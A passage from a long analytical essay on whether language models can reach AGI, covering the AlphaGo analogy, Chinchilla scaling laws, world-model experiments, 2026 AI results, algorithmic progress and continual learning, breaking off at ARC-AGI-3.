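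The next paradigm could also bring back more of AlphaGo. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, which have more in common with MuZero than with language models. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Silver and Sutton list what the field gave up when it moved to language models: human raters replaced value functions, human data reduced the need for exploration, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models. They suggest that the shift may have "thrown out the baby with the bathwater". If they are right, the next paradigm could be as different from language models as language models are from AlphaGo and still be quite similar to AlphaGo, since the comparison implies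 only the size of the change, not its direction.

How closely language models resemble AlphaGo depends on what one compares. DeepSeek's R1 is similar to the first AlphaGo in its training, since both fit Betker's recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. GPT-3 was less similar because it had no reinforcement learning. But R1 and AlphaGo have hardly anything in common in the knowledge they encode or in what people use them for.

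Sceptics of language models also disagree about how different the next paradigm will be. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander notes that Yann LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still be deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers), though not language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. By LeCun's standard, the move from AlphaGo to GPT-3 was a large change. But if only a departure from deep learning counts as a new paradigm, AlphaGo and Claude belong to the same paradigm, and the second step of the argument doesn't describe a paradigm change.

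Byrnes and Greenblatt have disputed whether the move from MuZero to language models was continuous. Byrnes finds it baffling to call it that, since the two are wildly different to make safe. Greenblatt replies that both are machine learning, that many of the same safety techniques should work on either, and that the change caused no large break in measures such as benchmark scores. He grants that researchers did not get from one to the other by gradual steps. The two largely agree about what happened, but Byrnes is asking how the systems work and what goals they might have, while Greenblatt is mostly asking how suddenly abilities arrive. Systems can change greatly in the ways Byrnes is asking about without a sudden jump in abilities.

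The argument supports only the claim that the next paradigm may differ from language models as much as they differ from AlphaGo. The history gives little reason to think that it will, or that there has to be a next paradigm. The parallel is also weak because no amount of further training at Go would have taught AlphaGo to write a letter, while it is less clear that the known gaps in language models are out of reach. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* recalls the old objection that these models think in a single pass and can't follow a long chain of reasoning. Developers got around that limit without abandoning language models, and they may or may not be able to do the same for the lack of lasting memory. A new paradigm also has less room to add generality than language models had after AlphaGo, because language models already attempt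 nearly everything people can put into words.

AlphaGo's method never stopped working. The program kept getting better at Go until DeepMind had no opponents left for it to beat. Transformer similarly reports little hard evidence that scaling language models will stop working any time soon, and calls the expectation that it will a hunch. The AlphaGo case is more useful against the opposite mistake of assuming that AGI will be a language model because language models are the best current AI. In 2016, the same reasoning would have suggested that AGI would be a program that played board games.

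### Language models as the old Go engines

Byrnes has also compared language models with the Go programs that AlphaGo surpassed. He did so in 2025, in an exchange with Greenblatt in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt had argued that nearly every paradigm lets developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning. He expected that human data would therefore help a new kind of AI progress fairly gradually through the human range, rather than leap from useless to superhuman. He pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to get through that range.

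Byrnes doubted that imitation would help. In his example, clever Alice hears Bob say something odd. She doesn't start saying it herself, and may well ask him what he means. If a module in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, Byrnes would expect it to interfere with her learning. Predicting what Bob would say is useful to her, but Byrnes counts that as a separate ability. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better in many other contexts. He also thought the example missed the point, because even if a brain can't use imitation data directly, the people building an AI may find a way to.

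As for the many years, Byrnes offered an analogy he called imperfect, in which language models correspond to the earlier Go engines and the new paradigm corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Language models are already in the human range in many but not all respects, just as the old engines played respectably but not as well as the best people. On this view, the old method climbs slowly through the human range, and the new method then quickly passes the best humans.

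Greenblatt replied that the analogy suggests a very different future from the one Byrnes expects. If it holds, language models will automate a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm appears, and the new paradigm will then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best humans. Byrnes's post, subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", predicts that superintelligence will arrive in a world not wildly different from today's, and he guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU could train a human-level system.

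The history of Go supports Greenblatt's view on computation. He expects that, in technology generally, a poor version comes before a good one and new abilities take a lot of computation when they first appear. AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Later versions needed less hardware. The one that beat Lee Sedol used 48 of Google's AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero beat that version using four. Byrnes bases his estimate on opinions about what the brain computes and how, so the record of Go programs can't refute it, but his own analogy doesn't support it either.

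The point about automation is less straightforward, because Go differs from most work. The old Go engines automated almost nothing, since hardly anyone pays for the second-best move, but a system somewhat worse than a good bookkeeper will get plenty of bookkeeping to do at a hundredth of the price. So Greenblatt's conclusion follows once language models are nearly as good as people at ordinary jobs, and the large software projects of 2026 suggest that in some jobs they are. Byrnes can still rely on the words "not all", because if language models fall short at learning an unfamiliar job, they could handle many tasks while people kept most of the positions.

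The analogy raises a further difficulty for Byrnes, because AlphaGo built on older Go engines. An Astral Codex Ten essay, excerpted in an index entry titled *AlphaGo*, calls the program a "discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines", and in playing strength it was. Its neural networks were new, but it took its Monte Carlo tree search from those engines, the strongest of which had also learned to predict human moves. The closest counterpart to Byrnes's brain-like AGI is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind did not publish until about a year and a half after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. If AI in general followed the same order, the first successful systems of the new paradigm would be built partly out of language models, and systems without them would come later.

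## What speaks for language models leading to AGI?

Whether developers can close the known gaps in language models depends partly on trends, and the best-measured trend is the fall in prediction error.

### The Chinchilla formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

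loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the same −log P that pretraining minimizes, averaged over all tokens. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

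DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94. Its predecessor, Gopher, had four times as many weights but only 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. The two took roughly the same computation to train, so DeepMind made Gopher too large for its data.

A model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data would need about a hundred times the computation. Its loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81, so the increase in scale would remove half of the error that scale can remove. The gain looks smaller in probabilities, since the typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 14% to 16%.

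Researchers have corrected these scaling laws more than once. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier version in 2020 that led developers to enlarge their models much faster than their data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats this imbalance as the one big exception in a field that otherwise kept its settings close to optimal. Then Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), read the data points off one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published constants fit them poorly. Their own fit puts E, the lowest possible loss, at 1.82 and Chinchilla only about 0.16 above it, not 0.25, which leaves less to gain from scaling.

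### From lower loss to new abilities

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how closely a model's loss still tracks its success at tasks, even though loss only measures how well the model predicts tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the connection is fundamental. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

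Pachocki also released OpenAI's measurements. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. The rise from 40% to 47% gives no indication that the model would prove new theorems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

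A language model can get much better at reasoning while its loss hardly changes, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens require no deep thought. In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the writer Gwern explains that memorizing facts reduces the loss a lot, whereas reasoning correctly only rarely helps to predict the next token.

Small improvements in a model's accuracy at each step can look like new abilities, because errors accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 13% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 82%. So the smooth fall in loss as models grow is a good reason to expect that larger models will do more, but nobody knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI.

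### Does prediction produce a model of the world?

Supporters of language models argue that better prediction should lead to understanding, because the easiest way to predict what happens next in some part of the world may be to represent how that part works.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on lists of Othello moves would learn to represent the board. Othello is a game on an 8-by-8 board in which players flip each other's discs. The small GPT they trained, Othello-GPT, was never shown a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of each square from the activity inside the first, and it was usually right. Finally, they edited that activity to represent a different position. The model's predictions changed to moves that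 were legal in the new position, which is good evidence that it was using its internal board to choose them.

Transformer calls the evidence on this question mixed because of a later study of driving directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always gave valid directions. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map those directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some physically impossible. Closing 1% of the streets cut the models' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

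The data probably explain much of the difference. Li's team used millions of games of random legal moves, which reach many unusual positions, while taxi rides mostly follow sensible routes. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random routes formed a better map. Prediction can therefore produce a coherent world model when the data require one, but a model can also score close to 100% without one.

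Both experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on most of what people have written. But they suggest that such a model might fail where its training data is thin. Human writing covers ordinary situations from many angles, perhaps well enough for a language model to learn a coherent picture of them. It covers new work least, and founders and scientists doing such work keep running into unexpected obstacles.

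### What language models did in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published its forced Navier–Stokes proof, which solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by showing that the speed of a fluid can become infinite. AI agents found the proof and a computer checked it. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the work took 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens, and he estimates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to think that much (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*).

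People chose the problem, and they may also have supplied the approach. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents turned an approach into a complete proof in less than four days. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy help from AI, released a proof of blowup without any outside force. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. That problem, about the distribution of prime numbers, also came from a person, Bernhard Riemann, who posed it in 1859.

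Claude translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of that work, put the AI bill at about $120,000, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In both cases the AI wrote most of the code, but it had an existing program to work from, which new projects lack. An existing program is an unusually complete specification, because a developer can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results.

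METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times human professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a little under an hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. The figure measures how long the work would take a person, not how long the model can work unsupervised, and the model fails half its attempts at that length. METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with a way to score them, unlike most tasks people are given at work.

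These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat what they have read, or that they lose track of anything long. But in every case, a person set a precise goal and there was a reliable way to check whether the AI had reached it.

### Is this still scaling?

Jared Kaplan, who helped formulate the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models could still have used more,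 since the claim covers only "most" of the models. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain in efficiency of nearly threefold a year. Growth in computation contributed even more to progress over that period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the more recent gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year.

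Capability can rise substantially with little change in pretraining loss, as OpenAI's models show. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The talk of a plateau in 2024 was therefore roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining.

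Then progress in pretraining sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the test set is small. Capability measures have not accelerated as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so even if the acceleration in loss is real, it is unclear how much it matters.

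"Algorithmic progress" usually covers everything that lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, including better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe (the network design, the training procedure and its settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of these and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

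The 2019 training text consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, dataset compilers started with scrapes of the whole internet and trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. These changes were useful engineering and did not involve a new theory of intelligence.

The study's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so its results may not hold at that scale. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it has little room, while a large one may do better with as much text as possible. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show. Combining the 2025 recipe with the 2025 text gave only about a 15-fold saving, less than the 44-fold saving that multiplying the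 two separate gains would predict.

Some improvements also yield large gains only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a network design that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company adopts such a design and then builds a larger model, there is no single correct way to divide credit for the gain between the design and the added computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such changes, together with better data, may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

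"Scaling" was a fair description of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when OpenAI kept the method and enlarged nearly everything, but it describes the years since poorly. The computation that models use after training has recently grown most. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole, and the Navier–Stokes run is an extreme example. The record therefore gives much more support to the view that language models can reach AGI with additions than to the view that they need only size. It also means that the trend depends on further improvements. Patel and Han warn that filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and they did not test whether text written by AI can extend it.

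### The barriers that fell

Many people find the record of failed predictions more persuasive than any curve. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls what people said about models and mathematics each year. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems, but perhaps only ones that nobody had tried. Patel's next example is Navier–Stokes.

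Scores on other tests have risen too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so 93% is close to the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

If people have been wrong every time they named something language models would never do, the next such claim deserves suspicion, but this record is biased towards tasks whose results can be checked. People can confirm that a model has done what was supposedly impossible only if they can check its work, and developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that test designers choose their questions with current models in mind, so several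 measures that speed up together may share a flaw rather than confirm one another. Replacing exams with unsolved problems, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests, ensures that a model hasn't seen the answers, but it doesn't help with work whose quality nobody can check.

Ord makes a similar point about mathematics, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. That is impressive, but it can also count against Patel's argument, because it means that solving the problem required less ability than people had thought. The same happened with chess. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could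 only play chess.

Unlike Deep Blue, language models also improve in other fields when they are trained on mathematics and code, though how far such training carries over is a question about reinforcement learning. Yet Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, which can solve Millennium problems but can't be his video editor. The barriers that language models have already overcome are strong evidence against any claim that they will never do a particular well-defined, checkable task, but much weaker evidence about whether they can edit a video to someone's taste or run a company.

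### A sceptic's forecast from March 2025

A detailed sceptical forecast made in advance is a fairer test than a list of failed predictions compiled afterwards, because such a list can easily leave out the good ones. Thane Ruthenis published such a forecast in March 2025, *A Bear Case*, which held that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI.

| Claim in March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
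|---|---|
| Each new GPT will improve less than the last, and GPT-6 will bring "nothing paradigm-shifting" | Roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining until late 2025, wrong about the finished models |
| Much longer reasoning will probably not lead to "math being solved" | Wrong about several of the most famous problems |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong, since computers have checked the proofs |
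| Software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough | Wrong for rewriting existing programs, less clear for new ones |
| Language models will remain tools, and AGI will come from a different approach | Undecided |

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis was most accurate about loss, the quantity that scaling laws measure. Ruthenis predicted that it would keep falling without making models proportionally more useful, and GPT-4.5 bore this out. But Ruthenis was wrong to expect the later stages of training to add little.

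Ruthenis was also unusually honest about what could undermine the predictions, writing that if mathematics were solved, the rest might no longer hold. Mathematics hasn't been solved, and by Ord's standard AI has hardly begun on its deeper part. Still, a reader in March 2025 would surely have taken AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that the condition was being met. Ruthenis also expected the evidence to have eliminated rival views by the end of 2025, but it has since shifted towards them.

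The undecided claim in the last row matters most for AGI. Ruthenis argued that real agency means staying on target even after a task has grown far beyond anything the system had memorized at the start. The 2026 results count against the strong version of this argument, in which models only fill in templates. But the Navier–Stokes agents had the same target for all 88 hours, while the target of a new company changes as its founder learns what customers want.

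Optimists have made mistakes too. In a 2022 essay, Gwern was right that scaling would continue and that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance. But he wrongly predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models. He also expected no major progress in self-driving cars, although Waymo's have since covered more than 200 million miles. Gwern predicted that lasting, continual learning would come naturally to models that kept training on new data. According to a later note in the essay, research still strongly supports this prediction, but developers don't yet use continual learning in practice.

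## Can a system trained by imitation learn to keep learning?

Language models lack continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. If someone explains a subject to a model today, the model will retain none of that explanation tomorrow unless the software around it has saved a note.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but form no lasting new ones. A model's weights hold more facts than anyone could learn in several lifetimes. Its context window is the text it can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a 300-page book, and newer windows are several times larger. Within that window, a model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from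 a few examples, which researchers call in-context learning, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

### Byrnes's argument

Many people hope that longer inputs or better notes will make up for this. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that they won't, and that training a model to imitate people who are learning won't help either.

His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q network, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. For each possible move, the deep Q network predicts how many points it will go on to score. After making the move, it shifts its weights to bring that prediction closer to

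reward + 0.99 × (its highest prediction in the new situation)

Suppose the network predicted 3 points for moving left, scored 1 point by doing so, and now predicts 4 for its best next move. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, so the update raises the prediction for moving left. After millions of updates, a network that began with random weights plays well without being shown how. Byrnes stresses that such a system gains new ways of understanding its world, whereas people who discuss memory in language models often think only about keeping track of information.

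Suppose a transformer is trained to predict each move a deep Q network makes as it learns the game Breakout, from the network's first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes says it wouldn't keep improving over another ten million moves until it played far better than anything it was trained on. The deep Q network improved because its update rule kept changing its weights. To keep improving, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input.

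An ideal imitator could do this. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every possible program, would eventually find the deep Q algorithm, and that program would keep improving. But it would need a computer with unlimited power. Training a transformer can find only the transformer that comes closest to the algorithm, and Byrnes doesn't expect even that one to contain a whole different learning system. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out with code that changes the weights, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

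Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics covered in its training data. It can't imitate the learning that changed him, at least not well enough to continue for years into a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes warns readers not to infer from his post that language models are dumb or that they can't possibly reach superintelligence, and he leaves open whether some other procedure could make them learn continually. In the comments he goes further and says RLVR can't teach a frozen model to learn continually either. That fits a commenter's objection that the argument is more about transformers than about imitation, because if frozen weights are the obstacle, it doesn't matter much how the developers set them.

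### How much learning fits into the input?

In-context learning does imitate some weight changes. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that one layer of a simplified transformer can have the same effect as one step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. Byrnes cites this result and accepts that future language models might match what a group of geniuses could learn in a minute, but not what they could learn in a century. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so at one step per layer it could imitate 96 steps in a single pass through the network, far fewer than the deep Q network's millions of steps.

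Some researchers believe they have already built a system that is trained by imitation and keeps learning, which Byrnes calls impossible. They record how reinforcement learning agents improve, train a transformer on the recordings, freeze it, and find that its score rises as it plays. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then doing it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat the boss, which isn't the same as learning how to learn. One commenter offered a paper in which the imitator improved faster than its teacher, but conceded that the imitator had probably trained on later and better play than the graph showed. As a fairer test, Byrnes proposes ending the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best and checking whether the imitator outperforms all the play it was trained on.

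Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. Trained on runs of 50 steps, the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. This informal experiment is a real example of imitated learning. But the rule only tracks a count and an average for each machine, which fit easily into a network's temporary state, whereas a deep Q network has hundreds of thousands of weights to update.

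### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's main argument against relying on long inputs is a thought experiment. A language model is trained on data that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and is then given several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover, or develop the subject further.

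To understand eigenvectors in linear algebra, a student must first learn what a matrix is and then what multiplying by one does. Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the layers that compute the meaning of "eigenvector" must come after those that compute the meaning of "matrix". The model has to rebuild this understanding for every token it writes. A student who studies the same material for a few months changes the "weights" in her brain, and from then on she understands it immediately.

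One commenter agreed that current models would fail but thought written reasoning could remove the limit. The model can write what its last layer has computed into the next token, which its first layer then reads. It might therefore write itself an explanation of matrices suited to its early layers, and reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that work.

Byrnes replied that such notes would just be another textbook. The original books already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation, he argued, and the model would bring no more understanding to its own notes than it brought to those books. The commenter still thought it plausible that good enough notes exist for some near-future model, though slightly less plausible than before. He added that automating AI research might not require learning at this depth, because there are plenty of easy improvements to find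 using existing concepts.

The limit on depth is real, but nobody knows how much new understanding a model can build within it. If each concept takes only a few layers, a large model might manage an introductory course but fail at a field that took a century to build. When Byrnes wrote, nobody had run the experiment, so his evidence was indirect. He noted that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, but they have another reason to do so, since training a subject into the weights once is cheaper than having the model reread the books for every user. His better evidence was that models do worst in large private codebases full of peculiarities.

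### Notes, documentation and the next release

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that for most practical purposes, models don't need weight updates to keep learning. When a model finishes a task, it writes short memories that stay in its context window, such as a note that the company wants answers in German. It also writes detailed documentation, which stays on disk until a later copy needs it. Coding agents already work this way, though not very well. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what every copy already had from training, and predict how a later copy will respond to the note. Some models also misuse the notes they have. In the essay's example, Kimi K2.5 always brings up an irrelevant note, which Claude ignores.

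The essay proposes training this skill with reinforcement learning. The model would do a task and write notes, and fresh copies of the model would then attempt further tasks with those notes. The reward would be the copies' combined score, minus a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the further tasks would be similar to the original, 10% very different and 1% identical. The very different tasks would also teach the model when to leave a note alone. The essay describes this method as an untested sketch.

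It also estimates how long the space would last. In a window of a million tokens, a model might need half for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which would receive the notes and shorten them.

In reply to a similar proposal, Byrnes imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who receives a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and has to design a cheaper lidar, a kind of laser scanner. When Grog looks up the safety limit for pulsed lasers, he has to ask what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was any use. Language models rarely seem this helpless, because pretraining has taught them something about nearly everything people have written down. Byrnes expects them to do no better than Grog in a field that doesn't exist yet.

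*Prosaic Continual Learning* partly concedes the point, accepting that notes give a model information but that its intelligence increases only with the next release. It replies that the next release comes soon, and that people depend on slow changes to long-term memory because their working memory holds only about ten items. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar argument by comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. These are good reasons not to demand that models learn as brains do, but they don't show that notes in particular are enough.

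Another commenter suggested treating the whole line of models as the learner. ChatGPT as a product now avoids many mistakes it made two years ago, because users complained and OpenAI retrained it. But OpenAI's staff do much of that learning when they decide what went wrong and what data would fix it. A company made up only of language models would have to make those decisions itself.

### Why developers don't simply update the weights

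Developers could also fine-tune a model from time to time on its own experience. One of Byrnes's critics long shared his doubts about in-context learning but found that they led to worse predictions. The critic now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. Byrnes agrees that this would count as continual learning in his sense, because code would be changing the weights, but he says the learning would come from that code rather than from imitation.

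Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. When a commenter pointed to a new system that was proving theorems, he replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before they had such programs. He added that time would tell.

The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at earlier tasks as it learns later ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a textbook chapter, traces the problem to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It can occur even in a network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose task A is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), which the network does with weights of 1 and 1. Task B is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Because x₂ is 0 in task B, training on it changes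 only w₁, which rises to 3, and the network then outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone leaves w₂ at 1.

Training on both tasks together would find that solution, and pretraining avoids much of the problem by mixing its subjects. A model that learned on the job would have to keep rehearsing old material. An older remedy instead protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, by minimizing

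loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after task A, Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for task A, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example both weights mattered equally. If F and λ are 1 and the loss on B is half the squared error, w₁ settles at 2. The network then outputs 2 instead of 3 on task B and 3 instead of 2 on task A, so it has half learned B and half forgotten A. Large networks have more room to avoid such conflicts, but a day's work also provides very little training data.

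*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two newer designs from Google researchers. Titans, published at the end of 2024, has a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. Surprising text causes a large update, and old memories gradually fade. The largest version had only 760 million weights. When fine-tuned for BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long text, Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on texts a million tokens long.

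Hope, the successor to Titans, has parts that learn at different speeds. In one experiment, researchers took Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, and replaced blocks that normally stay frozen with blocks that update at several speeds. They trained it on another 15 billion tokens, then gave it material on two languages with few speakers, first Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot much of the first language after it was given the second. With blocks that updated at three speeds, it translated almost as well as when it learned only one language.

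So updating at several speeds can largely prevent forgetting across two languages, though someone who changes careers has to learn far more than that. A model learning to translate also mostly attaches new words and grammar to concepts it already has, so translation is a weak test of Byrnes's claim. Updating the weights differently for each user would also be expensive, because companies could no longer save money by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights.

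Rewriting a model's instructions adapts it quickly to a new task but tends to make it worse at later ones. Distillation preserves what the model knows but is poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning is better at replacing them if the reward is reliable. In February 2026 Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces the weight changes that would teach another model its contents. Byrnes called such ideas cool but didn't count them as real continual learning, which in his view must be able to take a system from random weights to expertise.

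### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar while its weights stay fixed. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as part of a series of puzzle tests devised by Chollet, who thinks language models delayed AGI. According to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the test consists of 135 small games, some public and others held back for testing.

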